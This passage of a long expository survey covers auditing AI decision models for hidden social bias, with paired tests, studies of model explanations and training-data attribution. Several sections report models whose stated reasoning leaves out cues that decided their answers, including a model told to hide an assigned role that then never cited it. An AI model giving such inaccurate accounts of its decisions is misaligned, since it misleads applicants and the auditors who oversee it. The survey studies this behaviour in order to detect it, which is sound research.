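In an invented audit, a lender's model decides 1,000 loan applications twice. One version of each application gives the applicant's religion as A and the other gives it as B:

| | Approved as B | Refused as B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as A | 700 | 45 |
| Refused as A | 25 | 230 |

The model approves 745 applications under religion A and 725 under religion B, a gap of 2 percentage points. McNemar's test, published by Quinn McNemar in 1947, ignores the 930 applications that got the same answer twice and uses only the 70 that flipped. If religion made no difference, flips in the two directions would be equally likely. The test statistic is

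(45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) = 5.7

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 1.7% of the time. The figure would be 31% if the auditor had treated the two sets of decisions as coming from separate groups of 1,000 people, because differences between the people, which pairing removes, could easily explain a 2-point gap.

Language models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so some flips have nothing to do with the cue. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of CV screening, therefore uses the variation between repeated runs as its baseline. In the invented audit, if all 25 flips towards B are random, about 25 of the 45 flips towards A probably are too. In that case, religion probably changed about 20 decisions, but the auditor can't tell which ones.

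McNemar's test also misses effects that cancel out, such as a religion that helps 45 applicants and hurts 45 others. Counting all flips regardless of direction would catch these effects but would not show which group gets the harsher judgment. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gives the same caution about its measure of inconsistency.

An audit's result can depend on which cue the auditor picks, so an audit based on names may contradict one based on dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several cues to race and gender across three tasks and three models. The direction of the gap found with a single cue differed from the direction found with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

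### Reasons that change with the answer

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can leave out the cue that determined its answer. They planted cues in prompts, such as a suggested answer to an exam question. If removing a cue changed the model's answer, the cue had influenced it, even if the explanation didn't mention the cue.

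Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example inspired by that study. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with different strengths, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. They then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If age or skills had decided the choice, the model should now have preferred the 26-year-old man, but it chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time. The explanations often cited age and skills but never gender. After the swap, one explanation presented the older candidate's age as an advantage because it suggested experience.

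Newer models' explanations still omit planted cues, though less consistently. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) prompted two Qwen models to explain answers that a cue had changed. When the cue was the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, the explanations credited it in at most 1% of cases. When the cue was a hint in an exam question, the smaller model's explanations credited it in 9% of cases and the larger model's in 38%.

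A model's stated reasoning can also be wrong when nobody has planted anything. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When Karvonen and colleagues moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in 4 of 30.

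### A search for uncited biases

Models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study and Ahsan and Wallace's clinical study also left race out of their reasoning, but the researchers had decided in advance to look for race. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. Their program has four steps:

1. Propose concepts. The program sorts a task's inputs into ten groups and shows three inputs from each to a language model, which lists concepts that might sway a decision, such as gender or formal writing.
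2. Write pairs. A second model writes two versions of each input, one with the concept and one without it or with its opposite. A third model checks a sample of the pairs, and the program discards the concept if too many differ in unrelated ways.
3. Drop concepts that the model under test openly uses. These are concepts it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original inputs.
4. Test the remaining concepts on growing batches of pairs, using McNemar's test. The program also drops a concept here if the model cites it in more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

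Testing many concepts increases the risk of false alarms, so the program divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts tested. With 100 concepts, the threshold would be 0.0005, and the gap in the invented audit would not count as significant.

The researchers tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models decided whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. The table shows how many models had an uncited bias of each kind, and its size in percentage points:

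| Task | In favour of women | In favour of racial, ethnic or religious minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 |
| Loans | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 |
| Admissions | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |

No uncited bias favoured men or majority groups. For the six models other than Grok, the paper reports 22 results in favour of women and 21 in favour of minorities. Some of these results overlap, because the program often tested the same bias in several ways. For example, three of the gender results come from GPT-4.1 in hiring. The program also found preferences the researchers had not seen in earlier work, including preferences for fluent English and formal writing in loan applications.

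Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when their application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In the paper's example, the model justified the refusal by treating the applicant's debts as insurmountable, and justified the approval by treating the same debts as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Someone who read only one of these justifications would have no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

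The average effect is well supported, but the example is weaker evidence. The reported p-value and the 2,500 pairs imply about 350 flips, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. The program collected only one response to each version, so many of these flips could be random, including the one in the example.

The paper also understates the strength of some of its results. It reports that only 67% of the 52 biases found have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, but the researchers calculated these intervals with a method for two separate groups. That method ignores the pairing, as the calculation of the 31% figure did in the invented audit.

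### What the search can miss

If a model cites religion in 31% of flipped decisions, just above the 30% threshold, the program treats religion as cited and drops it, even though the reasoning omits it in the other 69%. Arcuschin and colleagues found that only 8.2% of concepts had citation rates between 20% and 40% in flipped decisions, and more than half had rates above 50%, so the exact threshold makes little difference to their results. But a model that cites religion in 60% of flipped decisions still gives many applicants an incomplete explanation.

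Dropping a concept early also leaves its effect unmeasured. For one race-related concept in admissions, 67.5% of Grok's ordinary answers mentioned race, compared with 6.0% of GPT-4.1's. The paper says the bias "operates identically in both models", but the program had dropped the concept for Grok before testing its effect on Grok's answers.

In loan decisions, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. The paper's definition counts this as citing the concept, but elsewhere the paper treats such cases as filter errors. An explanation that calls race irrelevant when the model decided by race is worse than one that omits race, yet the program could discard the case as openly explained.

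An edit can also change more than intended. To suggest an older job applicant, for instance, the program added jobs going back twenty years, which also gave the applicant more experience. None of the sampled pairs for age passed the quality check, which removed 42% of the proposed concepts overall. It may be hard to change an applicant's apparent age on a résumé without also changing their experience.

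Some flawed edits passed the check. The paper illustrates Gemma 3 27B's preference for formal writing with an applicant seeking a loan for a holiday. In the casual version, the applicant wants to "just relax and have some great times". The formal version describes a much-needed break for the applicant's family. The model may have responded to the mention of family instead of the style.

The program can't test for a bias that no one proposes. The language model that suggests concepts sees only 30 inputs per task and would probably not have listed a word such as "executed", which Amazon's hiring model favoured. Even a listed concept may be missing from the final results. In five runs of the loan test on Gemma 3 12B, the program found a gender bias every time but an ethnic bias only twice. When the researchers instructed a model to apply 40 secret biases, the program found 34 of them.

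### More reasoning and more openness

Chua and Evans found that models trained to reason at length acknowledged planted cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues found no such advantage for biases that nobody had planted. They compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built on the same base. Their program dropped concepts that the models cited, which removed 97.0% of the concepts that significantly affected QwQ's loan decisions and 97.2% of those that significantly affected the other model's.

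An instruction can also stop a model from citing an influence on its answers. When the researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a radical Republican, its agreement with the statements rose by 32 percentage points, and it cited the role in 48% of the relevant responses. When they also told it to hide the role, its agreement rose by 39 points, but it never cited the role.

Reasoning can change the decisions themselves. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* found that reasoning made judgments more consistent across demographic groups. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) separated the flips that reasoning removed from those it introduced, and found that reasoning created more biases than it resolved. Auditors therefore have to test a model with the reasoning settings its users will have.

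### Judging explanations by prediction

A good explanation should help people predict what a model will do in similar cases. If a model says it refused a loan because of the applicant's debts, people will expect it to refuse the same applicant with a different religion, and they can check. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit of an explanation as

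(accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 85%, for example, it provides a quarter of the possible improvement.

One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. A panel of five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted each model's answer to the second case in a pair, with and without its explanation for the first. Every model's explanations made the predictions more accurate, achieving 11–37% of the possible improvement. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer.

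However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the men.

In an income-prediction task, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the second case differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations mostly reflect the difficulty of describing complex reasoning rather than an attempt to hide social bias. The result is weak evidence against small hidden biases. If changing an applicant's sex alters a model's answer in 3 of 100 cases and its explanations never mention sex, someone who trusts the explanations will predict no change and be right in the other 97.

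*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's behavior, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers had changed the inputs.

Karvonen and colleagues chose harder cases, in which a model had done something unexpected. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function that produced random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. The researchers collected many such edits and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which ones would change the behaviour. It always saw the original conversation, and in some tests it could also use a tool that read Gemma's activations:

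| Tool | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle, which answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder with labelled latents | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. Their outputs usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect.

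The models' own explanations did not help either. After the researchers trained models on explanations backed by experiments, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong. The tasks may explain the difference from the results of Mayne and colleagues, since describing a decision about a few listed facts is probably easier than explaining a mistake in a long conversation.

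The most successful approach trained a model to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. This improved its predictions about new conversations and planted hints, but the model did not clearly outperform Opus 4.8. A different model trained on the same examples predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so the training seems to have taught general patterns in that behaviour. There was no sign that the first model was using information about its own internal workings.

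These results apply only to large effects. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. A religious cue that raised an applicant's chance of approval by 4 points would have counted as having no effect. The researchers also excluded steering and ablation, because changing the model's activations would have been too close to running the experiment that Opus had to predict.

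### The route from cue to decision

A well-made pair test shows that a cue changes a particular model's decisions on a particular task, and by how much on average. The size of the effect can vary greatly between tasks. Arcuschin and colleagues found that fluent English raised the acceptance rate in hiring by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of responses. In loan decisions, the effect was between 2.1 and 4.8 points, and the model did not cite it.

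The test does not show how the cue affects the decision. Claude may have favoured minority religions directly, or it may have been reluctant to refuse people who might face discrimination. Either could produce the same 3.7-point difference. The role of the written reasoning is also unclear. The more generous view of the applicant's debts may have led to the approval, or it may have justified a decision the model had in effect already made. The researchers acknowledge that comparing inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

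Testing more pairs of inputs can make some explanations less likely. QwQ favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points, which could reflect a general preference for people who speak another language. To check, the researchers added Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four other models. Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points in every model. The effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0 points, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model.

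The researchers think this points to an ethnic or cultural association, although none of the effects passed their strict test for significance. But Spanish is much more widely spoken in the United States than the other three languages, so a model might treat it as more useful at work.

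## Tracing a link to the training data

A pair test can show that a religion or language listed on an application changes a model's decisions, but not where the model learned to respond to it. Training-data attribution is an attempt to find the training examples responsible. The exact method is to delete an example, retrain the model in the same way, and compare the two models.

In the invented set of 1,000 résumés, 100 contained the word "women's" and the company hired 10 of those applicants, so the model predicted a 10% chance for résumés with the word. Deleting one rejected résumé from this group leaves 10 hires out of 99, and the retrained model predicts 10.1%. To reach the 30% that other applicants get, the developers would have to delete 67 rejected résumés. That raises the prediction by 20.3 percentage points, about three times the total of 67 separate effects of 0.1 points. Deleting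 a group of résumés can therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining a model once for every example is rarely affordable. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical technique to estimate the result from a single trained model. If the developers removed a training example z, the loss on a test case t would change by approximately

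(1/n) · ∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- n is the number of training examples, and θ stands for the trained model's parameters.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on z, and ∇L(z, θ) is its gradient, a list of the rates at which that loss changes with each parameter. L(t, θ) and its gradient are the same quantities for the test case.
- H, the Hessian, measures how quickly the gradient itself changes, averaged over the training data. Where H is large, the other examples hold the parameters in place, so removing z moves them less.
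- The raised T lays the first gradient on its side, so that the whole product is a single number.

A positive result means that z helped the model get t right. An auditor can also replace the loss on t with a prediction or a measure of bias. For one rejected résumé in the invented set, the formula gives a 0.1-point change in the prediction, which is almost exact. For 67 such résumés, it gives only 6.7 points because it adds up the individual effects.

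The formula assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training has found that point. Koh and Liang tested it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They chose an image that the classifier got wrong, then retrained the classifier repeatedly, leaving out one of the 500 most influential training images each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

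Neural networks usually violate these assumptions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers rarely train them to a minimum, and that the standard fixes to the formula change what it estimates. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers can only approximate it for a large model.

### Gender bias in newspaper articles

The clearest application to a social category is a study of word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings on about 1.4 million New York Times articles and, separately, on 29,344 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia. They measured gender bias with four lists of eight words: male words, female words, science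 words and arts words. For each science or arts word c, they calculated

g(c) = average similarity to the male words − average similarity to the female words

bias = (average g of the science words − average g of the arts words) / standard deviation of g

A positive score means science words are closer to the male words than arts words are. The average score was 1.14 for the newspaper and 0.96 for Wikipedia.

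The embedding method, GloVe, learns from a table of how often words occur near each other, so deleting an article subtracts its counts from the table. Brunet and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how each deletion would shift the vectors of the 32 words and thereby change the bias. To make this fast enough to do for every article, they treated some of GloVe's parameters as fixed.

The bias score varied more between training runs than it would from removing a single article, so the researchers checked the estimates by removing groups of 10 to 10,000 articles and training five new embeddings for each group. They tested gender bias and a harmless association between musical instruments and pleasant words. The squared correlation between predicted and measured bias was between 0.986 and 0.997. Removing the groups chosen by the method changed the bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases,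 compared with 2 of 36 for random groups.

Removing the 1,000 newspaper articles that contributed most to the gender bias, 0.07% of the total, reversed the bias score. The influence method underestimated changes this large but still ranked the groups of articles correctly. A simpler method based on word counts did much worse. On Wikipedia, removing the ten articles it selected reduced the bias by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten selected by the influence method.

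The 0.07% figure makes the bias look more concentrated than it probably is. Articles containing "astronomy" or "hers", each the rarest word in its list, were common among the most influential. A few articles can greatly change a rare word's embedding, and the score depends on only eight words per list. Removing 10,000 articles cut the score from 1.35 to 0.11 in word2vec, a different type of embedding, but that test used the same 32 words.

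Most of the influential articles made intuitive sense. Obituaries of male astronomers increased the bias, and "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" reduced it. But the article that reduced it most was about the risks of hormone therapy, and three of the next ten were about oestrogen. This is probably because a major trial of hormone therapy was called HERS (Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study). In lower-case text, the name is identical to "hers", so reports about the trial would put a female word among scientific terms. If this is right, the method correctly found that these hormone articles changed the score, but their effect had nothing to do with how the newspaper wrote about women in science.

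### Word counts in a language model's training text

Language models learn from far more text, and most research on the origins of their social associations has relied on counting words. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (*How Far Can Bias Go?*, 2024) studied OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the training data. They sampled the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and counted gendered words in sentences that mentioned 220 occupations. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The model's writing followed a similar pattern, but the share of women was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in the sampled text.

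The similarity suggests that the model learned the pattern from such sentences, but it could also have learned it from text that the count left out. To test the link, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, took saved copies of two OLMo 2 models from early in pretraining, edited the next portion of the data and resumed training.

Their measure of bias used sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". They selected sentences in which a model identified the right person when the pronoun matched the profession's stereotype, but not when the pronoun had the opposite gender. They then switched the stereotyped pronouns to the opposite gender in documents that mentioned these professions. This changed at most 0.7% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that portion of the data. Bias fell in both models, for both male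 and female stereotypes.

This is good evidence that pronouns in documents about a profession help cause the bias. However, each test used only 18 to 91 pairs of sentences, and the experiment covered a short stretch of early training, so the effect might not last.

Such word pairs are probably not the only cause. In a similar experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues took the portion of training text just before a model learned a fact and replaced every document that mentioned both halves of it, such as "Paris" and "France". The models' accuracy on those facts fell, but it was still 31 to 67 points higher than always giving the most common answer would have scored.

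### Ranking training examples for language models

Unlike word counts, influence functions do not require a guess about which words matter, but they do need a precise target. For the sentence "The nurse said she was tired", the most influential training examples might be about nursing or tiredness and have little to do with gender. Sindlinger and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing two sentences that differ only in the property of interest and subtracting a training example's influence on one from its influence on the other. An auditor could do the same with two versions of the nurse sentence, one using "she" and the other "he".

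To test how well influence scores rank training examples, researchers trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical pattern or fact, they also trained a model without the sentences that contained it. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the pattern or fact, the sentences were its source, and influence scores should rank them highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

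*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark of fictitious facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them. Stereotypes have no comparable set of known source documents, so it is harder to check whether an attribution method ranks the right training documents highest.

Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a popular influence method was worse than keyword search at finding documents that state a given fact. The influence method may still have worked, because a model may learn a fact mainly from documents that don't state it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which the researchers removed up to 100 top-ranked training samples and retrained from scratch. The original output was less likely after they removed the samples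 ranked highest by their gradient-based method than after they removed those found by keyword search. They tested only four outputs, all from small models.

Tests like this take a lot of computation even on a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 text sequences from a training set of 1,024. Repeating this with 50 random seeds, to average out differences between runs, took 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 Small. Fixing the seed may not be enough to remove these differences. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated the same training on the same data in the same order, which they attribute to splitting the work across several processors.

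If a bias comes from millions of documents, the effect of any one of them will be too small to distinguish from this variation. Removing documents in groups, as Brunet and colleagues did, produces a measurable change, but someone first has to choose the group. Influence scores can help with that choice, although they may badly underestimate the group's combined effect, as in the résumé example.

### Later stages of training

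Even a perfect account of the pretraining text might not fully explain the links in the model people use, because further training can change them. Thaler and colleagues also tested two versions of OLMo 7B that had gone through further training. The share of women in the text these versions generated was 10.5 and 27.1 percentage points higher than in the pretraining text.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the newer OLMo 3 through each stage. They asked it for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating anyone's gender. The second column shows how the odds of a female character compared with those for the pretrained model. The third shows what this would mean if the pretrained model had made half the characters women:

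| After this stage | Odds of a female character | Share of women, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 2.31 times as high | 70% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 2.77 times as high | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 3.14 times as high | 76% |

The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap widely, so only the increase over the pretrained model is well supported. In the fine-tuning data, female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, but most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither statistic accounts for the shift.

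Word counts may be especially misleading for preference training, which rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. In the preference data for OLMo 7B, Thaler and colleagues found an average imbalance towards men of 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Because the preferred answers were less skewed towards men, training could push a model towards writing about women even though both sets were skewed towards men. They suggest this explanation but did not test it by retraining.

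Influence functions can also rank preference data. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used them to help identify comparisons that favoured long or flattering answers. The results depended on the test cases, and with some test cases the scores seemed to reflect an answer's length more than its quality. An auditor looking for social bias would need test cases that separate the social category from everything that varies with it.

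Studies like those by Thaler, Nadkarni, Gadhia and their colleagues are possible because OLMo's developers publish the training data and intermediate versions of the models. The companies behind most commercial models do not, so outsiders can run pair tests on those models but cannot calculate influence scores, which require the training examples as well as the model's parameters.

### From influential examples to reasons

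Suppose an auditor has a perfect ranking for the invented hiring model, with the rejected résumés containing "women's" at the top. The auditor would know which decisions taught the model to mark down résumés with that word, but not why the company made them. In the health-cost case, a ranking might be even less useful, because every patient's record had the same unsuitable kind of label and no small group of records caused the problem.

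It can also be unclear why a model generalised from its examples as it did. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data. The model still learned the construction, because the data contained related ones. Similarly, some of the most influential newspaper articles in the study by Brunet and colleagues contained none of the listed science or arts words, only words with similar meanings. An auditor who deleted every sentence that mentions both women and nursing might find that the model still links them.

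Editing examples can reveal more than deleting them, and Koh and Liang's method can also estimate the effect of an edit. If switching the pronouns in a set of articles changes the bias about as much as deleting the articles, the pronouns are probably responsible for the articles' effect. Researchers could test the HERS explanation by replacing the trial's short name with its full title throughout the newspaper articles, retraining the embedding, and checking whether the articles on hormone therapy still reduce the bias.

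## Whether a social category can be named as the cause

When an auditor changes the name on a résumé, the new name may suggest a different social class or region as well as a different race. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, and those with typically White names got more replies than those with typically Black names. They chose the names using birth certificates and a survey, as Weinberger (2023) explains in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American but were not recognised as such by people in the survey. This confirmed that the remaining names signalled race, but did not rule out that they signalled other things too. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived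 and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which Black names also prompted beliefs about people's social class and criminal record.

Suppose a hiring model accepts applicants with White names 5 percentage points more often than those with Black names, but the gap shrinks to 2 points when every résumé shows that the applicant comes from a well-off family. The effect of race is 5 points if an association with poverty is part of how people perceive race, and 2 points if that association is separate from race. No pair test can determine which view is right. The same problem arises in tests that change an applicant's college.

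### The effect of perceived race

Some statisticians count something as a cause only if an experiment could in principle change it, and nobody can assign people a different race. Even if someone could change a person's race at birth, that would be the wrong experiment for a hiring dispute. As Weinberger points out, the person's whole life might have gone differently, and they might never have applied for the job.

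Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceived race instead. For each decision, the effect is

(outcome if the decision-maker perceives the person as Black) − (outcome if the decision-maker perceives the person as White)

with the rest of the file unchanged. The treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. This timing matters because later judgements may be results of that perception. If a prosecutor first sees a defendant's race and then judges how dangerous the defendant is, a study that compares only defendants judged equally dangerous will miss part of the effect.

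This approach suits a legal claim against a particular employer, and pair tests can put it into practice. According to the blog post *Causation and Manipulation, V*, it works for a specific jury or firm but not for "the public" or all US employers, because there is no single moment at which they perceive someone's race.

Greiner and Rubin's account is also hard to apply to the lending example, where the model approves people by postcode and never receives their group, so there is no perception of group to change. However, the second lender's model learned from the decisions of staff who had approved people by group, and on this account perceived group affected those decisions. An auditor would have to find out what the staff knew and when they knew it. The auditor could not learn this from the model, because it is identical to the first lender's model, which was trained on repayment records.

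Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether perceived race is a single thing that researchers can vary while keeping everything else constant. If perceiving someone as Black includes assuming that they are poor, that assumption is part of the cause being studied, and controlling for it removes part of the effect. On this view, the hiring model's effect is 5 points. A researcher might still prefer the 2-point figure, but that preference would rest on a view about which differences in treatment are fair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers who test for discrimination to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires, but they do not reject the tests themselves. An auditor of the hiring model could follow this advice by reporting both figures and saying what was held constant for each.

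### Race as a bundle of elements

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) argue that race consists of many elements and that researchers can study the effects of some of them separately. They recommend studies that expose people to a racial cue, such as a name, and studies that compare members of the same group who differ in one element.

The second kind gives a clear result for the lending model. Of the 50 people in group 0, the 45 who live in postcode 0 are all refused and the 5 who live in postcode 1 are all approved. Since they are all in the same group, the postcode accounts for the whole difference. But this is an effect of race only if the postcode belongs in the bundle, and correlation with race is not enough to put it there, since the sickle-cell test also correlates with race. An auditor would need to know whether people in that society treat an address as part of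 belonging to a group. Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow give no basis for deciding which elements belong in the bundle.

Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, welcomed their approach but suspected that such studies change the conditions in which people encounter race, not race itself or any of its elements. Weinberger similarly treats a name as a signal of race rather than a part of it. Bertrand and Mullainathan replaced a Black applicant's name with one the applicant might plausibly have had if White, instead of a random one.

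Weinberger compares this to testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test measures the effect of authenticity even though only the label changes, because labels are normally reliable. Researchers can use this method without agreeing on what race is. However, Weinberger admits it cannot separate race from class. Weinberger also sets aside cases like the postcode example, in which a lender treats mostly minority areas differently, because they are more complicated.

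### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, deal with such cases by building a causal model of the world around the decision. They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded facts, U the background factors that nothing in the model causes, and Ŷ the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if

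P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′. The notation A←a′ means that A is set to a′ and the consequences follow. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the person's background factors from what is known about them.
2. Change their group.
3. Work out everything that the group affects, including the decision.

Changing a person's group differs from editing one entry in a loan file. If people's group affects where they live, their postcode may change too.

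In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers. In a simple version, a driver's preference for red is x = u + a, where u is aggressiveness and a is 1 for that group and 0 for others. An insurer that sets premiums by x overcharges the group, even though its formula never uses race. Setting premiums by x − a corrects this by using race, so that everyone is charged for aggressiveness alone. Interventional SHAP would give race a score of zero in the unfair formula and usually a nonzero score in the fair one, so an auditor who looked only for a zero would approve the unfair formula.

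For the lending model, the result depends on how people came to live where they do. Each of the following histories would produce exactly the same mix of groups and postcodes. The last column gives the chance that a refused applicant from group 0 would have been approved as a member of group 1:

| How people came to live where they do | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 90% live in their own group's area, and 10% would live in the other group's area whichever group they belonged to | 100% |
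| Group determines the postcode of 80%, and the rest are split evenly between the postcodes for unrelated reasons | 89% |
| People's home town influences both their group (a religion, for instance) and their postcode, but group does not affect postcode | 0% |

In the second history, 45 of the 50 people in group 0 are refused. Forty of those 45 (89%) would have lived in the other postcode had they been members of group 1. The lending model follows the same rule in all three histories, so testing it cannot show which history is true.

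Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying such a causal model is a strong assumption. They would also question the last row, because they think anything that causes a protected attribute should usually be protected too. For example, if a person's race is protected, their mother's race should be as well. If home town affects the postcode, protecting home town would make the lender's rule unfair again. Someone therefore has to decide which attributes to protect, as well as specify the causal model.

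In the last row, the decision is counterfactually fair even though the approval rates are 90% and 10%. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, the much simpler condition that every group has the same approval rate. The argument must therefore rely on an assumption that rules out shared causes like the home town. A later paper rejects the equivalence in its title, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

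### Categories made up of their supposed effects

A more basic objection is that a causal model treats a social category as something separate from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) develop this objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, using a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. This gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. A causal diagram would show one arrow directly from sex to admission and another route through the choice of department. To measure only the direct effect, a researcher might ask how women would fare if men and women applied to mathematics at the same rate.

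This question assumes that researchers can change one arrow in a causal diagram while everything else, including what the category means, stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann disagree, arguing that people's association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, so changing it would change the category under study. Similarly, they argue, belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to measure the effect of Catholicism while holding that belief constant.

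Their best argument is that the supposed indirect effects of a category help to explain why direct discrimination is objectionable. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational, but earlobes have no wider significance in society. If schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be a more serious wrong. A method that strips away these indirect effects may therefore miss why discrimination matters.

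On this view, the table of histories addresses the wrong question about the postcode. If segregated housing is part of what it means to belong to group 0, a lender that refuses postcode 0 is acting on the group, even if its model learned the rule from repayment records. The refusal may still not be wrongful, since Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not think every such practice is. To judge it, an auditor would need an account of the practices that make up the group and a moral argument about lending. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose drawing diagrams of what makes up a category, but they leave open how to decide which features to include.

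Weinberger replies that a category can be socially constructed and still have effects that people can test. He takes an example from Kohler-Hausmann's earlier work, about a society in which ordinary people step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. Royalty exists only because of social practices, but a researcher could still give a commoner a cape and stick and see whether others step aside. This would show that people treat Royals differently on pavements, but it would not explain why Royals have privileges.

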